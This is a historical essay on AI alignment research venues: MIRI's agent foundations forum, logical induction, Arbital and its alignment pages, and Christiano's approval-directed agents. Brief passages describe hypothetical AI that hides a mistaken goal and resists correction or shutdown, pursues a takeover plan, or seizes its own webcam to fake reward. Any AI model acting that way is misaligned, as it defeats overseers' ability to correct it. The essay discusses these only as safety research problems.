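LaVictoire's welcome post originally described "recent advances in artificial intelligence and machine learning" as off-topic, along with anything that nobody could yet usefully formalise or model mathematically. Critics thought the forum needed both subjects.

One commenter on *New forum for MIRI research* thought the second ban would stop people discussing how to formalise a vague problem, and might encourage "cargo cult formalization", or mathematics for show. The ban also seemed to exclude existing designs for general AI that had no single mathematical model, such as the open-source project OpenCog, even if someone had experimental data. Another commenter worried that the first ban would put off AI researchers sympathetic to safety. A third called the forum an "anti-rationalist ivory tower" and refused to take part.

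LaVictoire rewrote the passage, and in the revised welcome MIRI discouraged "general" advances in machine learning and "non-technical philosophizing" unless they applied directly to a more relevant subject. General mathematical logic, philosophy of mind, futurism and human rationality were off-topic, with the same exception. People could now post semi-formal work, which was a bigger change than the revision to the machine-learning rule.

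Taylor, who was taking a master's degree in AI while working for MIRI, explained that a post arguing that deep learning could or could not learn human values would definitely be on topic, but a report on how well it did at standard tasks would not. She thought a small demonstration of value learning would also be on topic. One of the launch posts, by LaVictoire himself, was about modelling goal stability in machine learning. The ban was therefore narrower than it sounded, though the list might well have put off machine-learning researchers before anyone explained this.

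One critic went on to argue against theory-first research in general. The critic said that machine-learning systems at Google and Facebook were probably showing whisky advertisements to alcoholics, and that learning how to make even a recommendation engine respect its creators' values would help people immediately and be a better way to develop theory. In the critic's view, theory and practice nearly always advance together, as engineers find something that works and theorists prove why, then use that theory to improve it.

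The critic also thought that MIRI was studying the wrong kind of machine. Much of MIRI's work started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal agent, which considers every computable explanation of what it observes and chooses the actions with the best expected reward. No computer can run AIXI. The critic argued that practical AI and the human mind were both mixtures of special-purpose techniques, so a safety proof for the ideal agent might not apply to a real one. The critic also argued that a theory developed without regard for practicalities is useless until it is nearly finished. The critic expected general AI in 10 to 15 years, between 2025 and 2030, and asked whether MIRI would have practical results by then.

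Taylor replied that making AI safe with unlimited computing power was a fundamentally easier problem, and that it was hard to say much about the limited case before making progress on the unlimited one. Researchers could first design a safe AI that used an ideal method of prediction, then ask whether a practical method such as deep learning predicted well enough to replace it. Researchers had already derived practical algorithms from AIXI, and Christiano had worked on tractable versions of ideal reasoning. She was not convinced that engineering solutions would carry over to superintelligence, which might have to make kinds of critical decisions for which it had no training data. She answered the complaint that the uncomputable theory of AI was dead simple and no use by saying that she "would really like it" if the theory of Friendly AI were simple too.

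Her historical example was Turing, whom Muehlhauser had also used in the reading group. This time people challenged it, pointing out that Charles Babbage had designed a general computer about a century earlier, mainly for practical purposes, and that Konrad Zuse had built a working one, perhaps without knowing of Turing's paper. These objections weaken the example, though not completely, because Turing also proved that some problems can't be solved by any computer, which nobody could have learned by building one.

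The history matters less than either side thought. Soares and Fallenstein had already conceded that application often comes before theory. They argued only that some of the theory has to come first when mistakes can kill people. Examples of successful engineering do not refute that, because most engineers survive their failures and can try again.

The critic's objection about the wrong machine is harder to answer. The chess analogy works because practical chess programs search part of Shannon's tree. But if general AI turns out to be a mixture of techniques that approximates no ideal, there may be nothing for the theory to explain. Taylor's best reply was that researchers can state what a component has to do without saying how it does it, much as a programmer can use software without reading its code. Anything they proved from that statement would hold for any mixture of techniques that satisfied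 it. Someone would still have to show that the mixture satisfied it in new conditions, and she acknowledged that when circumstances change, past performance is only a guide.

They also disagreed about how much time was left before general AI. Taylor thought it was fairly unlikely within 10 to 15 years. She wanted half-solutions ready in case it did come that soon, but didn't know a good way to make them. Another commenter, who agreed with Muehlhauser, put the median date near 2070. A theory that is useless until nearly complete is still worth starting if there are 55 years left, but probably not if there are only 10.

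The critic proposed building no agents at all and using powerful AI only as a tool to enhance human intelligence, with its internal processes under constant audit. One commenter asked how this would stop others from building agents. Another argued that a tool has to plan to be worth having, and that a tool that plans well is just as dangerous as an agent. The argument dated back at least to the reading group's week on tool AIs, and both discussions ended without a system that anyone could examine.

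### Output in 2015

MIRI researchers and collaborators wrote 139 top-level posts on the forum in 2015, or between two and three a week, according to Malo Bourgon's *2015 in review* (2016). MIRI's full-time research team grew from three to six that year, and MIRI began paying research associates based elsewhere, including Benson-Tilsen, Vanessa Kosoy and Stuart Armstrong. Although the forum was public, most of the forum authors Bourgon names belonged to one of these two groups.

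Reflective oracles, one of the forum's main subjects, are a way for agents to reason about other agents as powerful as themselves. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. If each could predict the other perfectly, no pair of choices would be consistent, because whoever was about to lose would switch. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle, and it may answer at random when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. In the coin game, both players then choose heads half the time, which is the standard answer in game theory. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano turned this work into a paper, and Jan Leike later used it to solve an old problem in game theory.

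Kosoy developed a large body of research on logical uncertainty, called optimal estimators, without formally publishing it, and much of it was available only on the forum. This was the kind of early access that Fallenstein had hoped for. Researchers in the same programme could also reject ideas quickly. At a 2015 workshop, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed a conjecture that linked the length of a proof to what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. He and others revised it, and Sam Eisenstat showed that both versions were false.

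In MIRI's review of its own work, Malo Bourgon also compared each area's progress with what the institute had expected. Logical uncertainty and world-models, the most purely mathematical areas, did better than expected. Decision theory and Vingean reflection made the modest progress MIRI had predicted, and value learning, which had been a low priority, made limited progress. Corrigibility did worse than expected, and MIRI suggested that the problem might be less tractable than it had thought.

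### Logical induction

Work on logical uncertainty produced the best-known result of the period. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem using a box that contains a complicated machine. A ball dropped in at the top comes out of one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory can represent the uncertainty of a person who does not know which machine is in the box. But it assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows where the ball will come out, however long the calculation would take. It therefore cannot represent the uncertainty of a person who has the full plans but no time to study them.

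By the end of 2015 MIRI had divided the problem of logical uncertainty into two parts. The first was to make a reasoner's probabilities fit the logical relations it knows about. If a calculation can produce only one number, the probabilities that it produces 3 and that it produces 7 should add up to at most 1. The second was to make the probabilities fit observed patterns. After seeing enough digits of π, a reasoner should expect 8 and 3 to appear equally often, even though nobody has proved it.

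Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* describes how he got there. He had a proposal for the first half by late 2013 and mentioned it to Abram Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person at his local LessWrong meet-up. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the problem, and had a better proposal. In Demski's method, a program picks logical sentences at random and keeps each one that does not contradict those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up among the sentences kept. The two started a local group with MIRI's support in April 2014.

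After a visit to MIRI that August, Garrabrant set the group a problem he called the Benford test. In many fast-growing sequences, about 30.1 per cent of the numbers start with the digit 1 (the exact figure is the base-10 logarithm of 2). Some of these numbers are so large that nobody could calculate their first digit. A good reasoner should still give a 1 a probability of 30.1 per cent, rather than the naive guess of one in nine. The group failed at this for about six months, until Garrabrant found a method that worked in March 2015, which he called "really hacky and ugly".

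He then had one algorithm that passed the Benford test and another whose probabilities converged to something logically consistent, and he wanted a single algorithm that did both. His first MIRI workshop, in May 2015, set aside time for writing forum posts, and he used these posts as a major source of motivation. The forum's posts on the problem included *The Two-Update Problem*, *Subsequence Induction* and *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior*. For a while the two properties seemed incompatible. Soares, who posts as So8res, recalls in *All of So8res's Comments + Replies* that when Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, asked for MIRI's most important results of 2015, the first he sent was the incompatibility of two such frameworks.

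Garrabrant found the answer on his way to work in February 2016. He realised that both requirements were special cases of a rule about betting: a gambler who starts with a finite amount of money, sees the probabilities every day and bets whenever they like should not be able to win an unlimited amount. *Logical induction* (Garrabrant, 2020), which MIRI first released in 2016, develops this rule into a theory in which a reasoner's probabilities are prices on a market.

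Let φ be a sentence of arithmetic. A share in φ pays 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, and $P_n(\varphi)$ is its price on day $n$. A trader buys $T_n(\varphi)$ shares that day, where a negative number means a sale. A "world" $W$ gives every sentence the value 1 or 0. If $W$ is the real world, the trader's total gain after $n$ days is

$$G_n(W)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{\varphi}T_i(\varphi)\,\bigl(W(\varphi)-P_i(\varphi)\bigr).$$

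A world is plausible on day $n$ if it agrees with everything proved by then and obeys the basic rules of logic, such as that exactly one of φ and not-φ is true. The trader exploits the market if these gains, taken over all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, have a lower limit but no upper limit. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader who can calculate its orders in polynomial time exploits them. Polynomial time means that the calculation for day $n$ takes no longer than some fixed power of $n$. In symbols, every such trader satisfies

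$$\inf_{n,W}G_n(W)>-\infty\;\Longrightarrow\;\sup_{n,W}G_n(W)<\infty.$$

Nobody has proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a share in the conjecture is priced at 0.60 and a share in its negation at 0.50, a trader who sells one of each collects 1.10 and will have to pay out exactly 1, because one of the two must be true. The trader makes 0.10 in every plausible world, without waiting for a proof. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could repeat the sale every day and make unlimited gains, so the two prices must eventually add up to 1.

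Suppose that no proof ever settles the conjecture, but its price drifts towards zero anyway. A trader could buy one share at 0.50, another at 0.25, another at 0.125, and so on, without ever risking more than 1 in total. After ten purchases it would have spent just under 1, and its shares would be worth 10 if the conjecture were true. That remains plausible because nobody has refuted the conjecture, and the possible gain keeps rising with every purchase. A price that went to zero would therefore break the criterion. This means a logical inductor never becomes certain that an undecidable claim is false, and the same argument applied to the negation shows that it never becomes certain that the claim is true.

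The betting argument also applies to the Benford test. If the market price is 0.11 for each claim that some huge number starts with 1, a trader can buy one share at a time, waiting for each claim to be settled before buying the next. A thousand shares cost 110 and pay about 301. This profit disappears only if the price rises to about 0.30.

The remaining step was to show that such prices exist. Garrabrant told his colleagues about the idea, and Taylor noticed that they could restrict the traders to ones whose orders change continuously with the price. For a single sentence and a single trader, the argument is short. If the trader would still buy at a price of 1, it cannot profit at that price, since a share never pays more than 1. If it would still sell at 0, it cannot profit at that price, since a share never pays less than 0. Otherwise it buys at 0 and sells at 1, so at some price in between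 it does neither and cannot profit. For many sentences, a fixed-point theorem replaces this argument, and the algorithm handles many traders by combining them and limiting how much each can lose. Garrabrant and Taylor had the essential proof on the same day. Statisticians had already set odds so that a given gambler cannot win, under the name of defensive forecasting.

The criterion sets no deadline, so a market can be badly wrong for any finite number of days and still satisfy it. The algorithm is computable, unlike AIXI, but far too slow to be useful. By the standard Taylor had set out in the dispute over the topic rule, the first step had succeeded on one of MIRI's six topics, and the scaling down had not begun. The critic could reasonably have said they had predicted this.

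The forum gave Garrabrant deadlines and an audience, but by his account nearly all the help came from people he met in person. He met Demski at a meet-up, a lemma he needed in January 2016 came from Taylor's work on something else, and the decisive conversation took place in MIRI's office. His team then spent six months tidying the theory, and for much of that time they were unsure whether to make it public at all. Although MIRI had built the forum to make its research more visible, it kept this result, its most important, off the forum during those six months.

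### From 2016 to 2018

In 2016 MIRI announced that half of its research team would work on a new agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, while the other half continued with agent foundations. The new agenda was Taylor's, although a year earlier she had been the forum's main defender of starting by assuming unlimited computing power. MIRI also retitled its older agenda, originally *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, to show that it was one approach among several. Machine learning research was now directly connected to MIRI's mission, so it was on topic under the forum's rules.

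Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a grant in 2016, but So8res described its explanation of the grant as quite critical and said that one of the main criticisms concerned the older programme, the agent foundations agenda.

The IAFF's posts moved to the AI Alignment Forum in 2018. The research area outlasted the site but remained small. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third of its kind, with room for about 35 people.

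## Arbital, 2014–2017

Arbital was a website for explaining and debating ideas. Yudkowsky designed it, and the programmer Alexei Andreev ran it from 2015 to 2017 as a for-profit company. They hoped it would become a better Wikipedia. At its height it had about a dozen regular writers, most of whom explained mathematics. It also had a collection of pages on AI alignment, nearly all written by Yudkowsky.

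Andreev posted a history of the project, *Arbital postmortem*, on LessWrong in January 2018 after one of his investors asked for it. He warned that his memory was not particularly good and that some dates were rough, but Yudkowsky and the other two team members had reviewed the post.

### The plan

Yudkowsky pitched the idea to Andreev around the summer of 2014. Andreev thought it sounded like a mind map without the pictures. He looked up earlier attempts to organise knowledge, found that basically all were defunct, and said no. In January 2015 he still had no better idea for a startup, so he changed his mind. He reasoned that Yudkowsky had a good track record and that at worst he would build a useful tool for one person.

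He did not understand the whole plan until that summer. Arbital would first solve the problem of explanations, then debate, then notifications, then ratings that nobody could game, and finally karma, which would determine what each user could do. If the ratings worked, Arbital might also replace the business review site Yelp. Yudkowsky described all this in a 55-page document, which he had still not published when the project ended.

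Each explanatory page covered one concept and could have "requisites", other pages that a reader had to understand first. The software used these to build a reading path for each person. Some requisites recorded what readers wanted as well as what they knew. For example, in the guide to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, readers could ask for extra material on the mathematical foundations.

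A concept could have several "lenses", which *By Tag*, an index of Arbital, defines as pages that present another page's content from a different angle. For example, the fact that some infinite sets are larger than others had an intuitive introduction, an introduction for readers who knew a little mathematics, and a formal treatment for readers who knew a lot. Authors could link to pages that nobody had written yet, so others could see what was missing. Readers saw a summary of a finished page when they moved the cursor over a link to it.

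Arbital later added claims, which were pages that each stated a single proposition. Readers could enter the probability that it was true or mark how strongly they agreed, and any author could use the same claim in another post. This would have suited the reading group, whose participants argued in the middle of a thread about paperclips over whether an advanced AI would be a maximiser. On Arbital that proposition could have had its own page, and later writers could have cited it and seen how many readers accepted it. They couldn't have learned why from the numbers, though, since two people can both enter 60 per cent for incompatible reasons.

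### Three changes of product

Andreev expected to have a simple version ready within a few months, but the date kept slipping as he learned more about the plan. He wanted to release something small and ask people about it. Yudkowsky thought people could not give useful feedback on a product like this until they had used it, and that he could bring in users once it was ready. Around April 2015, Andreev showed some people what he had. They found it interesting but thought it might not be for them.

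At the end of 2015 he launched a private version for MIRI, whose staff took many months to start using it. By then he had built a question-and-answer system, but hardly anyone had asked a question on it. He later thought he should have tried to move the IAFF to Arbital, because the forum's members already had things to discuss and were easy to reach.

Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined around April 2016. The main subject was meant to be AI safety, but the team thought a site on that alone, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would never gain wide acceptance, so they switched to intuitive explanations of mathematics. Nearly everyone they asked wanted to read these, but almost nobody wanted to write them. The dozen regulars wrote a few pages each week, and the site had between 50 and 200 readers a day, most of them redirected from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' rule.

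To show what Arbital could do, Yudkowsky wrote a new guide to Bayes' rule and Soares wrote one to logarithms. Many people loved the Bayes guide, but Andreev could not tell whether they liked Arbital's format or just Yudkowsky's writing. Meanwhile, the team spent months on the requisites system, trying to get about 30 pages to work together exactly right.

In August 2016 Arbital's team raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky. Around then the team stopped following his instructions. He had often overruled them, always with a decent reason, and they lost time waiting for him because he did not work in their office. He was also the only person using the product seriously, so they sometimes built features that suited only him, and a few that he never used.

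The three of them stopped working on explanations and built a claims feature, which they offered to bloggers in the community around LessWrong. Andreev liked one result, a page of predictions from Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex. But nobody was in charge any more, and they discussed every detail at length.

Andreev burned out at the beginning of 2017 and spent a month playing video games. He came back convinced that most people in the community wanted better online debate but would not put serious work into improving it. Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to continue with claims, and left. Andreev started again alone on Arbital 2.0, a social network for mathematicians, who had little good software for blogging with formulas. Users would be able to run several channels, so that others could follow their mathematics and skip their politics. He emailed more than 100 mathematics bloggers and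 got a good number of enthusiastic replies. But from the summer he could hardly bring himself to write code, and by the end of the year he had given up. He closed the company and arranged for MIRI to take over the software.

### Whether anyone tried the design

Several commenters on the postmortem thought the team could have discovered the problem much sooner. One pointed out that every version of Arbital relied on many people writing for it, that the team got evidence they wouldn't each time it looked at what users did, and that asking people beforehand would have taken less effort. edanm, an entrepreneur, suggested three tests: asking for articles before building anything, putting one guide on a plain web page with only the reading features, which might take a week, and inviting the guide's readers to sign up for a newsletter. He also couldn't find a business plan in the post. Andreev replied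 that the team had definitely planned to make a lot of money, but that there were too many steps between what it was building and any income.

Yudkowsky answered that his design would have given people reasons to write, but that the team ran out of time before building those features. He had never expected the versions it did build to attract many users, and had told the team so. When someone else remarked that Arbital lacked a good plan for incentives, he replied that he had designed a solution from the start and was not stupid, a reply that readers voted down to −5.

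Andreev estimated that the team had built about 15 per cent of what Yudkowsky had in mind, and that describing even that part precisely would take some 200 pages. One commenter concluded that the project's failure was weak evidence about the idea, because nobody had tried it. Others asked to see the 55-page document and the design notes. habryka, who had worked at Arbital after Andreev's break, doubted that these would help much, because people who had read what Yudkowsky wrote and had several long conversations with him still proposed ideas he considered very bad.

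The critics and Yudkowsky were partly addressing different questions. Asking potential writers in early 2015 would have shown whether they would write without rewards, which they probably wouldn't have, but not how they would respond to rewards that did not exist yet. But the plan put ratings and karma last, although Arbital needed writers from the beginning. And if only Yudkowsky could tell whether a version was faithful to his design, he could blame any failure on the team having built the wrong thing.

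The best evidence about rewards comes from Qiaochu_Yuan, whom the team asked for mathematics pages in 2016 and who contributed only a few small edits. He was happy to answer questions on Math StackExchange, where the person asking thanks whoever explains the answer. On Arbital he would have had to choose a topic and write for nobody in particular. Rewards might have fixed some of that, but he also disliked the format, and karma would not have helped there. If he wrote part of a sequence, readers' understanding would depend on other people's pages that he had not checked, and if he wrote all of it, he would have to keep the whole sequence in his head.

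Wikipedia gets volunteers to write under similar conditions. An early member of Czech Wikipedia wrote in the comments that most of its articles come from a dedicated core of editors, who give each other feedback and can gain real power. He saw almost no planning for such a community at Arbital. Andreev mostly agreed, but said that Eric Bruylant, who had worked with Wikipedia's community, had done some of it part-time.

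### The alignment pages

Arbital's index lists 16 pages under open problems in AI alignment. Yudkowsky is credited with 15 of them and Soares with one, on corrigibility. At least eight more alignment pages by Yudkowsky appear under other headings. The index covers only part of the site, so the total number of alignment pages was higher. Christiano's blog on AI control was also on Arbital, where people debated his proposals.

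Most of these pages cover one way a plan for safe AI might fail, or one thing a safe AI would have to do. The page on mild optimisation is about a machine that paints one car pink when asked, and does not go on to cover the universe in pink cars. Another explains why an AI that is unsure what is right might still resist being switched off. A third is about how to teach a machine from examples what a burrito is, so that the next thing it makes is certain to be a burrito.

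One commenter on the postmortem rated these pages above Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for giving people a concrete understanding of AI safety. Few people knew about them, though. Another commenter had searched LessWrong for links to Arbital and found almost none outside its wiki, and a third had found the pages by accident after somebody on the IAFF mentioned them. Yudkowsky could easily have attracted more readers by sharing a page on Facebook once a month. Someone suggested that he preferred not to send people to an unfinished product.

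### The diamond maximizer

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked for the description of a program that, on an impossibly large but finite computer, would make about as much diamond as any agent physically could. Nobody has to be able to run it. He chose diamond because it is easy to define. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, and it counts as diamond while it has covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, with exactly four other carbon atoms. Let $\tau_i$ be the total time that carbon atom $i$ spends in this state, measured along the atom's own path through space and time. The score for a whole history of the universe is then

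$$U=\sum_i \tau_i .$$

A thousand atoms that stay in diamond for ten years score the same as ten thousand that stay for one year, so the agent has a reason to make diamond early and keep it.

This goal avoids the difficulty of writing down everything that people value. It also differs from the reading group's goal of ten paperclips, because the programmer wants a universe full of diamond. The problem is how to get an agent to produce it.

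Several difficulties remain even with almost unlimited computing power. The program runs on a physical computer, so it has to understand that it is part of the world it is changing. Otherwise it might drop an anvil on that computer without expecting to stop thinking. It also has to keep the same goal when it rewrites itself or builds other agents to help. If it meets agents similar to itself, it faces the same problem as the two identical programs in MIRI's agenda, and it also needs a theory of logical uncertainty.

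Yudkowsky then removed these difficulties too. In the "unreflective" version, the agent runs on a computer that nothing in the world can damage or alter, and it never meets another agent like itself. It still has to find the diamonds in its model of the world. He called this problem ontology identification, since a model's ontology is the set of basic things it represents as existing.

In a companion page, *Ontology identification*, he tried to build such an agent out of AIXI-tl, a limited form of AIXI whose hypotheses are all the programs below a certain length and running time. Each program predicts what the agent will observe next. The best predictors presumably contain some description of the world, but that description could take any form, so there is no general way to look inside a program and count the diamonds. Only the predictions, such as the next bits from a webcam, have a known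 meaning. A programmer could tell the agent to maximise pictures of diamonds, but it would take over its webcam and show itself pictures.

Yudkowsky's next attempt restricted the hypotheses so that diamonds would be easy to find. He supposed that the programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them, like physicists around 1900. Each hypothesis is a simulated universe of indivisible atoms, and each atom has a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The agent measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms and nothing else. He called this agent AIXI-atomic and gave it a fixed rule for working out what its webcam would show in each simulated universe.

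The real universe does not consist of indivisible atoms, and eventually the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. It cannot conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allows that. The simplest explanation left is an enormous computer, made of indivisible atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside this imaginary computer, and nobody can predict what it would do in the real universe.

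Adding quantum hypotheses would not solve the problem if the goal still counted only indivisible carbon atoms. Let $A$ be the hypotheses with indivisible atoms and $Q$ the quantum ones. The agent chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected score,

$$\sum_{h\in A}P(h)\,U(h,a)+\sum_{h\in Q}P(h)\,U(h,a).$$

A quantum universe contains no indivisible carbon, so $U$ is zero for every hypothesis in $Q$ whatever the agent does, and the second sum disappears. Even if the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it lives in a quantum universe, its choices depend only on the other 0.1 per cent. As Yudkowsky pointed out, an agent that assigns zero probability to quantum universes behaves exactly like one that does not care what happens in them.

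A diamond collector who learned about the nucleus would decide that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and would go on collecting diamonds. Yudkowsky called this step utility rebinding, and wrote that nobody had even a candidate formula for it. People can do this, though not always easily. He compared AIXI-atomic to a person who learns that everything is made of atoms and concludes that love and free will have no place in the world.

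Rebinding also raises cases that the original goal did not cover. Carbon-14 has six protons, but it has eight neutrons instead of the usual six. An agent whose goal was written before anyone knew about neutrons has no instructions about whether to count it. Yudkowsky compared this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have only some of the mental abilities we value in people. His own definition of diamond allows any number of neutrons, so carbon-14 counts, but he could write it that way only because he already knew about neutrons.

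Today's programmers know about quantum physics, and no practical AI would represent the world atom by atom anyway. Yudkowsky thought this would make the problem arise sooner. A practical agent would model an aeroplane in terms of wings and a chemical in terms of atoms, and would switch to more efficient representations as it found them. Any of these switches could leave its goal referring to something missing from its new model, long before the agent discovered any new physics.

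He sketched some possible solutions. If every hypothesis had to describe causes and categories, "diamond" might be, say, category 803,844, and the agent could look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. But Christiano had pointed out that distant superintelligences might simulate many copies of the AI, and so make themselves the most likely cause of whatever it saw. Programmers could instead write a search for anything with the structure of diamond and rerun it each time the agent's model changed, but they would have to understand the model well enough to guess how it represents carbon. The agent could also ask the programmers whenever it was unsure, though it would then have to find them in its new model, which is the same problem.

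Yudkowsky concluded that people who cannot solve this problem for diamonds probably cannot solve it for human values. That follows if an AI's goal is a formula applied to an explicit model of the world, but it is less clear if the AI learns what diamonds are from examples. Someone later argued on LessWrong that a sufficiently robust image classifier might be enough, because when researchers altered a picture until such a classifier labeled it as a different animal, people saw the new animal too. They admitted that this was not sufficient by itself. But researchers can at least test how easily a classifier can be fooled, which they could not do with AIXI-atomic.

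In a comment on the diamond page, Christiano doubted that the problem was much easier than the one people cared about. If he was right, it was a good illustration but not much use as an easier problem to solve first.

### Wiki pages and dated posts

Yudkowsky's definition of diamond originally required each carbon atom to be bonded to exactly three others. Malcolm Ocean, a reader, asked whether it should be four and added a picture of the molecule. Three bonds would make graphite, so an AI pursuing this goal, which was chosen because it was easy to define, would have filled the universe with the wrong material. The reply beneath his question was "Yep. Fixed, thanks." The edit history shows that the number was changed in one place and, in a later edit, in the other. On a blog, the mistake might have stayed in the text with the correction in the comments, where many readers would have missed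 it.

Links also made the pages shorter. Unlike the IAFF's short posts, the pages did not require readers to know the background already. *Diamond maximizer* takes a few minutes to read because it leaves most of the argument about ontology to the companion page, which newcomers can reach through a link. Yudkowsky could also improve the companion page without editing the pages that linked to it.

The disadvantage is that the text under discussion can change or disappear. Ocean's question makes sense now only because he quoted the old definition. An earlier version of the page also said the definition would work as long as the physical universe was roughly as we think it is, a qualification Yudkowsky later cut. *Ontology identification* is about what happens when that assumption fails. Anyone who had replied to the qualification would have been left arguing with text that was no longer there.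 The October 2013 conversation is easier to use as evidence because its text shows what five people thought in that month.

Statements on a wiki are also hard to date. *Ontology identification* says that "at the present" nobody has proposed a way to do probability theory with maps of the world at several levels of detail. A reader would take that as a claim about 2015 if it appeared in a post from that year, but on a wiki it looks like a claim about today, and it becomes less reliable once people stop editing.

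A post also appears on a particular day, so people read it at the same time and reply to one another, as they did in the reading group. Only two readers commented on the diamond page. Christiano suggested a cleaner version of the problem using reflective oracles, but nobody added it to the page.

### The move to LessWrong in 2025

In 2018, one of the developers of LessWrong's new software wanted to copy Arbital's link summaries and claims so badly that he had to stop himself from building them before the site was finished. On 20 February 2025, a LessWrong post announced that the site had imported Arbital.

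*Diamond maximizer* and *Ontology identification* are now part of LessWrong's wiki. The diamond page's argument and list of unsolved problems are unchanged, and the import kept the page's edit history, including the versions with graphite. The main change is that the pages are now on a site that most of their likely readers already used. In 2018, a reader who recommended Arbital's alignment pages had to warn others that they loaded slowly, and people complained that nobody on LessWrong linked to them.

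By the end of the project, Andreev had come to a similar view. He wrote in *Arbital postmortem* that AI safety had become respectable enough for its own site, and that if he tried again he would build the site Yudkowsky had first asked for, one that explained AI safety. But he thought the main shortage was of good writing and people who would read it.

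## Personal blogs and the arguments made on them

Bloggers chose their own subjects, decided how rough a post could be and controlled the comments. A post on the IAFF had to relate to MIRI's research problems, and strangers could vote down a post on LessWrong. A blogger could also spend years on an idea that nobody else was working on. But people who disagreed often did so elsewhere, where the blog's readers might never see it.

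### Paul Christiano's blog on AI control

Christiano posted on the IAFF, but he developed his own plan for safe AI on his Medium blog, AI Control, which he later renamed AI Alignment. In *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, he described its contents as "speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems". The Future of Life Institute, which was distributing $10 million from Elon Musk for research on AI risk, supported the blog with a grant. By February 2016, Arbital had copies of 41 of the blog's posts.

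Paul Christiano was a graduate student for most of this time. In introducing an interview with him, Filan (2021) said he finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017, then did alignment research at OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team.

### Approval-directed agents

Most people who wrote about AI safety assumed that an advanced machine would pursue a goal, and asked how to give it a good one. In a post from late 2014, which survives as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano asked whether the machine needed a goal at all. He imagined an overseer called Hugh and a machine called Arthur, which chooses what to do in three steps:

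1. List the actions it could take now.
2. For each one, predict how Hugh would rate it, from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think.
3. Take the action with the highest predicted rating.

Arthur picks the action $a$ with the highest expected rating $\mathbb{E}[R(a)]$, where $R(a)$ is the rating Hugh would give it. A goal-directed machine picks the action with the highest $\mathbb{E}[U\mid a]$, where $U$ measures how well the outcome meets its goal. Arthur would drop the takeover plan from the reading group's paperclip story at the second step, because Hugh would rate it terribly however many paperclips it produced.

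Christiano's own example is a bridge. Arthur thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing under the car, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is in fact best and 0 to everything else. Arthur then expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for turning back, so it crosses, and runs a one in a hundred risk of disaster to avoid a delay. One remedy is for Hugh to take off very little for too much caution and a great deal for a collapse. With a rating of 0.999 for turning back, for example, Arthur turns back:

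| Hugh's method | Action | Rating if the bridge holds (99%) | Rating if it collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the best action, 0 for others | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 1 for the best action, 0 for others | Turn back | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Ratings that reflect the stakes | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Ratings that reflect the stakes | Turn back | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Hugh could also rate Arthur on what it knew at the time, and give a high mark for crossing only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Christiano thought Hugh should probably do both. Either way, Hugh needs some idea of what Arthur is unsure about.

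An agent like this is limited by Hugh's judgment. In chess, Arthur plays the moves Hugh would think are good, which may not be the moves that win. Christiano accepted that Arthur's decisions could be no better than the weaker of Arthur and Hugh allowed, but he thought the proposal was still useful because Hugh only has to rate actions hypothetically. A thousand Arthurs can predict what Hugh would say while he lies on a beach. The hypothetical Hugh can spend hours on a decision that takes Arthur a fraction of a second, and can have assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight.

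The main attraction of approval-direction was that mistakes would do less harm. If programmers give a goal-directed machine a slightly wrong goal, it has a reason to hide the error and resist correction. If Hugh, the human overseer, is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur, the approval-directed agent, does careless work and Hugh notices. Arthur also has no separate reason to protect its design, since it will change its reasoning or even its overseer if Hugh would approve. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano applied this to Yudkowsky's example of a machine that considers taking its user's brain apart to learn everything the brain contains. The machine wouldn't need to be very intelligent to predict that the user would object.

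Christiano himself questioned whether Arthur would be useful without an extremely powerful overseer, and whether programmers could define approval by giving examples. He thought the most important question was whether an intelligent machine could avoid having internal goals. For instance, Arthur might run a calculation *because* it wants to predict Hugh better, which is already a small goal. He proposed that Arthur choose its internal steps by approval as well, down to the level where a program simply carries out its next instruction. He also gave an example that a programmer could try in 2014, though it was a much smaller problem than controlling a superintelligence. He had recently written a function that used a crude rule to choose between two methods of optimisation. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his choice, or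 to ask him when it was unsure.

### How wrong can the prediction be?

Christiano later grouped approval-directed agents with machines that imitate their user and machines that learn the user's short-term preferences. He called them all "act-based agents", a name he credited to Yudkowsky. In his post on these agents, also copied to Arbital, he compared the right understanding of human preferences to a point inside an enormous crater. He argued that a machine that landed anywhere in the crater would do things like consult the user and avoid manipulating them, which would eventually bring it to that point. Even a very vague understanding of people would be enough for it to know that they don't approve of being killed.

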